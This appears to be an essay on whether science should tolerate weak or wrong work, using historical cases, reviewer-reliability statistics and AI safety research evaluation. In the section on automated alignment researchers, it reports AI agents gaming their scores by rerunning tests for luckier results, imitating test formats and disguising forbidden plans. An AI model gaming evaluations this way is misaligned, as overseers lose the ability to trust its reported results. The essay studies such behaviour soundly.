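Park already had the idea, but Herbert gave physicists a reason to care about it by turning a dull question about measurement into a puzzle about sending messages faster than light. Ortigoso finds it plausible that physicists needed something like that before they would pay attention. Even so, few of them did for a long time. Ten years after publication, Wootters and Zurek's letter had 29 citations and Dieks's paper had 11. Citations rose sharply only in 1998, after other researchers had built up the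 field of quantum information and two of them had suggested that imperfect copying might be possible. By then people had strong reasons of their own to ask whether they could copy a quantum state. Even without Herbert, they are unlikely to have missed a two-line proof for long, so he probably brought the theorem forward by some years.

The theorem doesn't fully explain why FLASH fails, either. According to *Experimental test of the no signaling theorem* (2007), quantum mechanics allows imperfect copies that are good enough for Bob to pick out a signal from the noise, if there were one. There is no signal because nothing Alice does can change the odds of Bob's results as long as he doesn't know hers. Ghirardi and two colleagues had published a general argument of this kind in 1980, and Ghirardi thinks their paper probably led Herbert to add the laser to an earlier design. If so, the mistake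 was productive partly because competent critics had already answered a worse version of it.

Herbert belonged loosely to the Fundamental Fysiks Group, which met weekly in Berkeley from 1975 and hoped that quantum mechanics would explain psychic phenomena. The historian David Kaiser drew a much larger lesson from the group in his 2011 book *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, arguing that its free speculation helped start quantum information science. Schweber (2011), in a review with the same title, agrees that Herbert prompted the theorem but finds the group's connection with quantum encryption tenuous. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in a blog post also named after the book, liked it but thinks its physicists ended up contributing mainly to a "much larger swamp of dubious claims about quantum physics". Anyone who credits the theorem to tolerance of the group should also take into account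 the dubious claims Woit describes.

### Good work that reviewers turned down

Mario Capecchi's work on gene targeting is probably the most famous example of a good project that reviewers advised against. Gene targeting lets a biologist alter one chosen gene in a living cell. In 1977 Capecchi was injecting DNA into the nuclei of mouse cells through tiny glass needles. In *A Personal View of Gene Targeting*, he recalls that one cell in three took up a working gene this way, compared with about one in a million by the method other researchers used. Oddly, when he injected many copies of a gene at once, the cell joined them in a row, all facing the same way.

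Capecchi and his colleagues showed that the cell had done this by homologous recombination, in which matching stretches of DNA line up and exchange pieces. Biologists had assumed this process existed to shuffle genes in the cells that make eggs and sperm, so finding it in ordinary body cells was a surprise. If Capecchi could get the cell to match injected DNA with its own copy of the same gene, he could change any gene he liked.

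In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH for money to test whether DNA injected into a cell could recombine with the matching sequence in a chromosome. The reviewers thought the injected DNA had almost no chance of finding its match among the cell's roughly three billion base pairs, the units that make up DNA. In *Mario R. Capecchi* (2007), an interview for the Nobel Prize website, he says he also expected this to be rare, but thought a sensitive enough test might detect it. He planned to put a defective copy of a gene into a chromosome and then inject a second copy with a different defect. A cell could get a working gene only by recombining the two, and he could grow the cells in conditions that killed all the others, so he would be able to see one success among a huge number of failures.

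The NIH funded Capecchi's application, but for its aims other than gene targeting. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* quotes him as saying that the reviewers were "unequivocally negative" about gene targeting and that he put almost all his effort into it anyway. If he had produced nothing in four years, his NIH funding would have ended. By 1984 the method worked in cultured cells. Capecchi recalls in *Gene Targeting* that the review of his next application began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". Biologists later used the method to find out what hundreds of genes do in living mice.

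The reviewers were partly right, because injected DNA that enters a chromosome lands in a random place about a thousand times for every time it reaches its target. But they underrated an experiment that could pick out the rare successes. A careless version of the project, without that selection step, would probably have found nothing. So the case supports funding speculative projects when the researchers have evidence for the idea and a good way to test it. It also suggests that funders should let researchers move money between aims, because doing so kept this project going.

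In about 1970, in his paper *Conjugate Coding*, Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes that nobody could forge. Each note would contain particles whose spins pointed in directions that the holder didn't know, and trying to copy the particles would damage them. Peres says that the journal *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* promptly rejected the paper because computer scientists couldn't understand its physics jargon. The paper finally appeared in 1983, and according to Ortigoso many people now think it laid the foundation of quantum cryptography.

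Lower standards would not have helped Wiesner much, because readers of that journal would have found the paper as baffling as the referees did. He needed a referee who knew physics, or an editor who would tell him to send it elsewhere. The idea survived because he told people about it, including Charles Bennett, who later worked with Gilles Brassard to design the first quantum system for exchanging secret keys.

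The reception of one neural network paper shows how fashion can affect peer review. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal connections. In the 2000s most computer vision researchers preferred to choose by hand which features of an image a program should look for, such as edges and textures. Clément Farabet, Yann LeCun and two colleagues built a network that learned its own features and used them to label every part of a scene as road, sky, building and so on. They submitted a paper on it to the main computer vision conference for 2012. The network beat the published results on three standard sets of images and ran much faster than its rivals, but the reviews were mostly negative. LeCun withdrew the paper and wrote to the organisers, complaining that reviewers had treated the lack of hand-designed features as a fault.

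A leading machine learning conference accepted the paper that same year. A few months later, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the best-known image recognition contest by such a wide margin that most of the field soon switched to the method. So the reviewers delayed Farabet and LeCun by only months. The description of the reviews also comes from LeCun himself. But this is the clearest of the rejected cases in one respect, because the paper already contained the evidence, as scores on tests that the reviewers themselves used.

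These researchers were held back because their work looked improbable, unreadable or unfashionable to the people judging it. Funders and editors would not have helped any of them by accepting sloppier methods, and would have let in more work to compete with theirs.

### N-rays, polywater and cold fusion

Some wrong claims have attracted a lot of work and produced very little. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected them by watching a faint spark or a glowing screen in a dark room and judging whether it got brighter. Over the next few years more than a hundred scientists published roughly 300 papers on the rays, and some reported that the human body gave them off. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on, but the experimenters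 went on reporting the same readings. Wood published his account in *Nature* that September, and interest outside France collapsed. Physicists learned nothing from the episode except why an observer shouldn't know which result to expect.

Polywater took longer to disprove. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet chemist, found that water condensed in very thin glass tubes was thick and syrupy and didn't freeze or boil at the normal temperatures. Boris Deryagin, a much better-known chemist in Moscow, took up the work, and by 1969 laboratories in Britain and the United States were studying what they thought was a new form of water. They published several hundred papers. The samples were so tiny that chemists had trouble analysing them, but when they succeeded, they found ordinary water full of impurities. Denis Rousseau at Bell Laboratories showed that the infrared spectrum of polywater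 looked much like that of his own sweat. Deryagin conceded the mistake in 1973, more than ten years after the first report but only about four years after the American work began in earnest.

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved cold fusion, meaning nuclear fusion at room temperature, by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Fusion normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Laboratories around the world dropped other work to try it, and most found nothing. By November an advisory panel to the US Department of Energy had recommended against a special research programme. Utah still spent about $5 million on a cold fusion institute, which closed in 1991, and a Japanese government programme spent about $20 million before it ended in 1997. A small group of researchers has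 worked on cold fusion ever since the announcement.

In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion, which cost about $10 million and involved about thirty researchers. Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no sign of the effect, but they had built better instruments for measuring heat and learned how to pack more hydrogen into metals. In 2025 Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published another result in *Nature*. They fired deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at a palladium target, which causes a little fusion by well-understood physics. When they also loaded the palladium with deuterium using an electric current, the fusion rate rose by about 15%. The apparatus used billions of times more energy than the fusion released. The experiment doesn't support what Fleischmann and Pons claimed, but it produced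 a real finding that came out of work on their idea.

That finding came more than 25 years after the original announcement, from a team that used careful controls, published a negative result and changed direction. A supporter of tolerance could still count it as a late benefit, but the careless start may have caused some of the delay. After 1989 the subject had such a bad name that young researchers risked their careers by working on it, and one reason for the Google project was that few mainstream scientists had worked on it. Low-quality work can crowd out good work by making a whole topic disreputable, even if it adds little to what researchers have to read.

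These episodes also cost little compared with what the world spends on research. Each claim was startling, so other laboratories rushed to check it, and they could do so within weeks or months. Most wrong papers are neither so startling nor so easy to test. Few people check a dull claim that fits what they already believe, so it can do more damage. The 1954 study that missed the ulcer bacteria was more careful than Blondlot's work, but it misled people for far longer.

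### Whether accepted ideas hold back better ones

Several scientists think bad ideas often hold back good ones. In *Throwing the book at bad ideas* (2015), Philip Ball compares their view with Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The cosmologist Joe Silk has written that Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy held back Copernicus's. The physicist Steven Weinberg argues that the fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme came close to putting the sun at the centre but then gave in to Ptolemy's view, and that Descartes's muddled physics delayed the acceptance of Newton's in France. If they are right, phlogiston should be judged by how much sooner chemists would have recognised oxygen without it, even though it causes no trouble today.

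Ball disagrees. He says nobody sticks with a theory while knowing a better one exists, and people often had good reasons for rejecting ideas that turned out to be true. Ptolemy's system accounted for the observations fairly well for centuries. Max Planck suggested that energy comes in small packets but treated them as a mathematical convenience, and there was no widely accepted evidence that they were a basic feature of nature until 1907. Ball doesn't think the idea would have been a good theory if Newton had proposed it without evidence. He adds that experiments seldom settle a dispute cleanly, since a theory's defender can usually blame the instruments or some other assumption.

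This is a fair defence of the people involved, but it doesn't show that the old theories caused no delay, because a theory can be reasonable to believe and still keep people from looking for alternatives. Weinberg's French example is the most persuasive because it includes a comparison. Scholars in Britain and France could read the same book by Newton, but the French, who already had Descartes's theory, took longer to accept it. Even this comparison is weak, though, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

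If accepted ideas do cause delay, stricter review is unlikely to prevent it. The claims of Ptolemy, Descartes and the 1954 study would have passed any review of their time, because the reviewers would have believed them. The argument better supports keeping some rival approaches going, as Zollman's models suggest, and paying people to retest results that everyone relies on.

### What cases can and can't prove

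A single case can refute a sweeping claim. Herbert's paper shows that a wrong paper is sometimes worth having, and Capecchi's case shows that expert reviewers can misjudge an excellent experiment. A well-documented case can also test an explanation; the date on Ghirardi's report, for example, tests Peres's account. But individual cases can't show how often wrong or rejected work leads to discoveries, which anyone setting a policy needs to know.

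Herbert's example is subject to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the examples that got through some selection and forgetting those that didn't. We know about Herbert because a theorem followed. Ghirardi says that physicists have published innumerable schemes for faster-than-light communication since the 1970s, all of them flawed, and most taught nobody anything new. A 1998 proposal by Daniel Greenberger relied on an operation that quantum mechanics forbids, but Ghirardi and a colleague refuted it only in 2012, because nobody had discussed it until then. *Arrival-time distributions as a probe of the preferred foliation* (2026) proposes yet another scheme, and compares it with Herbert's failure and the famous result that followed.

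Whether wrong papers are worth the time they take depends heavily on how many forgotten schemes led to nothing. Suppose ten experts each spend a week on every wrong paper before everyone agrees that it is wrong. If one wrong paper in 20 provokes a discovery, each discovery takes 200 weeks of expert time, or about four working years, which is well worth it. If it is one in 1,000, each discovery takes about 200 working years. We can't infer the rate from the story of Herbert and Peres, which would be the same in either case.

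Peres's choice makes the rate even harder to estimate, because he recommended a wrong paper whose error looked interesting rather than one picked at random. By his own account, he also predicted what would happen. If referees can often do that, journals could publish a few promising mistakes, preferably with the referees' objections, and reject the rest. But Peres wrote about his prediction after it came true, and any referees whose similar predictions failed have had little reason to write about them.

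Survivorship bias also hides the discoveries lost when researchers gave up on rejected work. Capecchi's case is known because he carried on after the reviewers advised him not to. A biologist who took such advice in 1980 and moved to a safer project left no discovery and probably no record beyond a file at the NIH. The famous rejections therefore come from people who were unusually stubborn or had other funding. These cases may make filters look less harmful than they are, because the work nearly always got done in the end.

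To measure the value of tolerance in any of these cases, we would need to know what would have happened without it. We can sometimes make a reasonable guess. Oliver Smithies was working towards gene targeting independently and succeeded at about the same time as Capecchi, with whom he shared the Nobel Prize, so biologists would probably have had the method within a few years even if Capecchi had given up. Park's forgotten proof and Ghirardi's report suggest something similar about the no-cloning theorem. But we can make these guesses only because somebody else had the same idea and left a record. We have no such evidence about an idea that only one person had and that a reviewer talked them out of.

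## Whether good work can be recognised, before or after it is done

Peres saw that a wrong paper was worth publishing, but Capecchi's reviewers did not see that his experiment was worth funding. How much weak work a field should tolerate depends largely on which case is more typical. If nobody can tell good proposals from bad ones in advance, a funder may as well back many different ones and wait, but if reviewers can tell fairly well, extra weak proposals mostly waste their time. In some fields, though, finished work is so easy to check that the number of failed attempts hardly matters.

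### What better judgement is worth

The earlier calculation of the best of many tries gives the quality of the best proposal in the pile, but a funder has to find that proposal. Suppose a reviewer scores every proposal, and the correlation between score and quality is r. At r = 0 the scores are worthless, and at r = 1 they are perfect. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve and we measure both in standard deviations from the average, a proposal with score s has an expected quality of r × s. So if the funder picks the top-scoring proposal out of n,

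expected quality of the pick = r × expected best of n

| Correlation (r) | 10 proposals | 100 proposals | 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A reviewer whose scores correlate with proposal quality at r = 0.3, choosing from 1,000 proposals, does no better than a reviewer with r = 0.63 choosing from ten. In both cases, the top-scored proposal is expected to be about 0.97 standard deviations better than average. Adding proposals is a poor substitute for better judgement, because the weaker reviewer would need more than ten billion to double that figure.

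Having more proposals to review may also make judgement worse, as advocates of filtering fear. Going from 100 proposals to 1,000 raises the expected quality of the best one by 29%, so the funder gains only if r falls by less than about 23%. If tiredness lowers a reviewer's r from 0.5 to below 0.39, the funder would do better with 100 proposals.

The first camp can fairly reply that impact matters more than quality. The quality of a weak reviewer's top choice is still uncertain, and when impact rises steeply at the top, an uncertain choice has a higher expected impact than a safer one of the same average quality. In the earlier invented example, where each standard deviation of quality multiplied impact by about 7.4, the weak reviewer's pick from 1,000 proposals would have about 6 times the average impact, and the better reviewer's pick from ten would have about 4.3 times. The weak reviewer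 has to read a hundred times as many proposals to get that advantage.

A funder can also improve its judgement by having several people read each proposal. The average of k reviewers' scores has a correlation with quality of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

where c is the correlation between any two reviewers. If reviewers agree only because each of them dimly sees the same quality, c equals r². Suppose a funder can pay for 100 readings by reviewers with r = 0.3. If it gets one reading of each of 100 proposals, its pick has an expected quality of 0.75. If it gets ten readings of each of ten proposals, the averaged scores have a correlation of 0.70 with quality, and the pick rises to 1.09. But if reviewers also share prejudices, so that c is 0.3 and not 0.09, ten readings give a correlation of only 0.49 and a pick of 0.76. More readers cancel out random errors but not the errors that they all make.

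### How well reviewers do

The strongest evidence that reviewers can judge work in advance comes from the NIH. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) traced the results of more than 130,000 R01 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among these funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The pattern persisted after they adjusted for the researcher's publications, past grants, career stage and institution, so the scores reflected more than a good CV. Scores also predicted high-impact papers better than they predicted the number of papers, which is evidence against the view that reviewers can recognise only competent routine work.

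The data cover only funded grants, so they leave out the proposals that reviewers liked least. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants with the best scores and found that the scores were a poor guide to which of those grants would do well. Both results can be true, because reviewers may be able to tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one without being able to rank the strong ones. When money is short, that ranking decides who gets funded. The average result is also compatible with the penalty for risk that Azoulay and Greenblatt found at the same agency.

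NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested whether its decisions are repeatable. In 2014, two separate committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021, the organisers repeated the test with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report disagreement on 23%. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

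In the bell-curve model, that much disagreement implies a correlation of about 0.57 between two committees. If they agreed only because both could see the same quality, each committee's r would be the square root of that, about 0.75. But committees can also agree because they share a fashion, as LeCun's reviewers seem to have done. Even perfect agreement therefore wouldn't show that their judgments were right, and 0.75 is an optimistic estimate.

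Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often the papers had been cited. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that reviewers' scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This may be partly a statistical effect, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and so little variation weakens any correlation. Even so, scores that are most informative at the low end are more useful for keeping out bad work than for finding the best.

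*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) found something similar in medicine. It followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and 808 were eventually published somewhere. On average the journals judged well, since papers that editors rejected without review were later cited less than papers they rejected after review, and papers with worse reviews were cited less than papers with better ones. Yet the journals rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

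That last result is weaker evidence than people often take it to be that gatekeepers can't recognise outstanding work. If the journals had drawn 62 of the 808 papers by lottery, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. Still, if editorial judgement had correlated with later citations at even 0.3, the journals would have missed all 14 only about one time in 40. Acceptance by a famous journal also tends to raise a paper's citations, which should have put a few accepted papers in the top 14 whatever their merits. So these editors were probably not much better than chance at picking out the most cited papers, although their choices were reasonable on the whole. Fourteen papers are too few to show that they were worse than chance.

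In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers mark down novelty. They ran a real grant competition at a medical school and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers. Highly novel proposals, which combined topics that earlier papers had not combined, got lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialty. Because the assignment was random, we can't attribute the lower scores for novelty to novel proposals going to hostile reviewers.

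If reviewers tend to score novel proposals too low, adding more reviewers won't correct the error. We can't tell from the experiment whether the scores were too low, because Boudreau and colleagues compared them with novelty and not with what the projects later achieved. Novel proposals may deserve somewhat lower scores if they fail more often.

### Judging AI safety proposals

Reviewers of AI safety proposals may have less to go on than reviewers in medicine. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can judge such proposals, and first had to find out how far human experts agree. They started with 93 project ideas that researchers had written for a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, and used one of the company's Claude models to generate 135 new proposals in the same areas. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the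 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Afterwards, they agreed with researchers outside their conversation 49% of the time, so talking did not help overall. It helped only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Those judgements, which made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons, matched outsiders' preferences 68% of the time.

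In the bell-curve model, 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers, and so an r of about 0.3 for each, which matches the weak reviewer in the earlier table. This estimate is rough and may be too low for ordinary grant rounds. The proposals all came from the same AI model and had already passed several rounds of selection, so they were probably closer in quality than typical applications.

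Judging by the transcripts, more careful reading would probably remove some of the disagreement but not most of it. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. But 23% of the disagreements were about facts that nobody knew yet, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

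To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time, or 83% if they count only the 50 pairs in which a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs, and the other models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance.

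Some of the models' mistakes came from dwelling on how well a proposal answered its question, although they, like the experts, had instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but did much worse than chance on the 18 whose proposals answered the same one. Its score also rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. Both results suggest that later models could do better.

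Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November, and they did no better (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance. A score below chance on 92 pairs may be bad luck, or the model may consistently rate highly something that the experts dislike. Either way, a funder couldn't yet use these models to sort safety proposals.

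A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 did little written reasoning and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure what experts can do at their best. It matters less for studying how proposals are filtered, because busy reviewers often work quickly too.

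A deeper problem is that nobody carried out the projects, so the expert's preference might itself be wrong. Other tests use later outcomes instead of expert opinion, but these have their own faults. *TastyBench*, by Mahajan and colleagues (2025), ranks papers by how fast they gather citations, which favours efficiency improvements that many other researchers can reuse. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far short on concrete approaches. A correct idea that surprised everyone would do badly on this test, because nobody else would have published anything like it.

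### When checking is cheap

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, and reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

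They could do this because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The checking program applies the same rules whether a famous mathematician, an amateur or an AI model wrote the proof, so its users don't have to judge whether the author seems competent or the approach looks promising. If Claude had produced a thousand wrong proofs first, Lean would have rejected them, and this would have taken some computer time.

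People still have to check by hand that the theorem in the file is the one they care about, that its definitions mean what they should, and that the author hasn't assumed anything extra or left a step unproved. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which anyone can compare with the theorem in a new proof. In the Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves discussions among Lean users, a reader pointed out a problem in an earlier supposed proof of the hypothesis. Its author admitted to misunderstanding how Lean treats the range of values for which a function makes sense, described the first version as more of a sketch than a finished proof, and posted a new one. Such mistakes are easy to make, but an expert can find them without reading millions of lines.

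The cost of checking also determines whether a rough filter is worth having. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right. If each check costs 10 cents, finding a right answer costs $100 on average. If each check takes an expert a week and costs $5,000, finding one costs $5 million. A quick skim that passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, like the reader's in the earlier example, would cut these costs by about three quarters but lose a fifth of the right answers. Many people would accept that loss to save $3.75 million per right answer found, but few would accept it to save $75.

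Strict filters are therefore most useful where checking takes a lot of work, but reviewers in those fields often have the least reliable evidence. A mathematician who wrongly dismisses a Lean proof will find out within a day, but a reviewer may never discover that they were wrong to dismiss a theory about the goals of future AI systems, so they have little chance to learn from the mistake.

AI models, too, seem to judge research better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. The model chose experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by human experts on each problem. To reach the same score, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the top model, Opus 5.5 (plausible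 range 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison with *TASTE* is loose, because it used different models and tasks. But in *TASTE* a model gives one verdict on a plan that nobody has tried, while in *TasteVal* a bad guess wastes one experiment and the model can correct it.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Progress on some AI safety problems can also be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (obeying harmful requests in disguise). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to two days. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and send the result to a separate program for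 scoring.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and a perfect one. They combined three to five tests so that failing to improve on any one of them reduced the total to zero, and they kept another test hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

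For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the humans could not revise an idea after submitting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. The best-of-many calculation applies to luck as well as to quality. If 150 methods were equally good, the one with the highest score would on average look about 2.6 standard errors better than it was. A fresh test guards against this, because a method that won by luck is unlikely to be as lucky again.

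The agents produced a lot of mediocre work, and it did little harm. They proposed 1,601 methods, many of them slight variations on one another, and 98% of those for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Scores still kept rising because agents could build on whatever had worked, whereas in the model of independent tries such repetition adds little. In one run without the shared forum where agents read each other's results, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that failures are useful when somebody records them.

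When work is easy to check, people and agents are tempted to improve the score without solving the problem. A monitor flagged 39 of the methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had retested the same model hoping for a luckier result. Others imitated the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. A less obvious problem was damage to the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But the best methods lowered scores for following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. They passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

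### Safety questions that are cheap to check

Tolerating weak work does little harm when someone can quickly find out that it is wrong. A fair amount of AI safety research can be checked this quickly, as long as the question is narrow enough.

| Question | Way to check | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does a theorem about agents follow from its assumptions? | Write the proof in Lean | The definitions may not capture anything important |
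| Does a training method make an existing model less sycophantic? | Run tests that its inventor has not seen | It may damage abilities that nobody tested |
| Does an attack get past a model's safeguards? | Try it | A failed attack doesn't rule out others |
| Does a published result hold for a newer model? | Rerun the experiment | It may not hold for the next model |

On these questions, a funder or forum can accept work from strangers, beginners and AI agents, because the answer doesn't depend much on trusting the author, but somebody has to run the checks. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* argues that researchers never repeat some important safety results on the newest models, although one well-placed person with enough funding could probably do it. The organisation Second Look Research spent the summer of 2026 on such replications. It found, for example, that the results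 of Google's experiments on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning still held for the more capable GPT-5.5.

Other central questions have no such test. Researchers can measure whether a model makes false statements under pressure, but to show that it means to deceive, they have to work out what it believes and intends. Forecasts of the risks from future systems can't be checked against those systems until they exist. Researchers also struggle to check methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge themselves, because the people grading the results may miss the errors. Experts can spend a lot of time on a weak paper about one of these questions without establishing that it is weak.

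Many questions fall somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. The team also didn't test whether its improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Researchers could check both with today's methods, but each attempt would take far more than half an hour on one chip, so a funder would have to be choosier about which ideas to try.

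## Whether AI safety depends on its best work or its worst

How much weak AI safety research matters depends on what people use it for. The search for new methods looks like a strong-link problem, because everyone can copy one good method and ignore the failures. But deciding that a system is safe to release looks like a weak-link problem, since one mistaken assurance can cause harm even if the rest of the research is good. Companies sometimes have to make that decision before anyone can check the safety research behind it.

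In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as a default ingredient in many language models, because developers can add it to other kinds of training at moderate cost. But the method depends on strong assumptions, such as that human raters recognise good performance. If raters miss subtle errors, the models of every developer who copied the method share the same flaw. A successful method can therefore become a weak link once everyone relies on it.

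### From proposing ideas to relying on them

Suppose that each of 50 independent proposals has a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 64%, and more such proposals would raise it. Now suppose that companies release 20 systems, each after a safety assessment that is 97% likely to be right. The chance that all 20 assessments are right is 54%, and it falls with each further release.

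Testing comes between these two stages. Suppose a field produces 1,000 proposals, of which ten would work, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Nine good proposals and about 50 bad ones pass, so a company that picked one of these at random to rely on would be wrong more than four times in five. A second, independent test would leave about eight good proposals and two or three bad ones. If the field relaxed its standards and produced 10,000 proposals with the same ten good ones, it would need a third test to get a comparable result. A field can therefore tolerate more weak proposals if it also does more testing.

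The tests also have to fail for different reasons. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 times. But if they share an assumption that is false 5% of the time, and all fail when it is false, they will all miss at least 5% of dangerous systems. A fourth test based on the same assumption would not lower that minimum. For a similar reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend several independent safeguards of different kinds in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of interpretability (the study of the computations inside AI models).

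A wrong paper that nobody relies on can waste readers' time, but it can't make a release unsafe. This is a reason to be much stricter about the evidence for a release than about what researchers may post.

### Research that makes a risky release look acceptable

Some people worry that safety research can itself do harm. A company can't sell a household robot that regularly injures people, so it has a commercial reason to keep the robot off the market. Safety research might remove the common, visible failures and leave a rare, catastrophic one. The company could then sell the robot, and if the rare failure happened, most of the harm would fall on others.

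Suppose that a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 5%. It knows the chance is 20%, so it holds back. Researchers then halve the true risk to 10%, but the company believes they have cut it to 4% and releases the system. The research has made the system safer but raised the risk to the public from zero to 10%. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research would have halved the public's risk. Whether the research helps depends partly on whether companies would have held back without it, and they are less likely to hold back when they are racing each other.

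*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four problems that could make alignment efforts counterproductive. It notes that alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety, and recommends that governments and others acting in the public interest specifically support work that reduces accidents or misuse. This distinction is hard to apply. RLHF, for example, can make a model both less likely to produce harmful answers and more useful to customers.

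In the example, the harm came from the company underestimating the risk. It would not have gone ahead if it had known the risk was still 10%. Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk of interpretability research. They imagine a team that checks 30% of a model's computations for signs of deception, finds none, and reports that the model has no mechanism for deceiving people. They think the team should state exactly which parts it examined. Such research could be careful throughout and still mislead a company because of one overconfident sentence in the conclusion.

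### Shimi's argument for productive mistakes

Shimi's essay is about the search for ideas, and it gives a doubt and a benefit for each of several alignment research programmes. One programme tries to get an AI model to report what it knows, a problem the Alignment Research Center had set as a challenge. Shimi disagreed with how the center stated the problem and with every proposed solution, but thought the challenge had been useful because it pushed people either to solve it or to explain why they couldn't.

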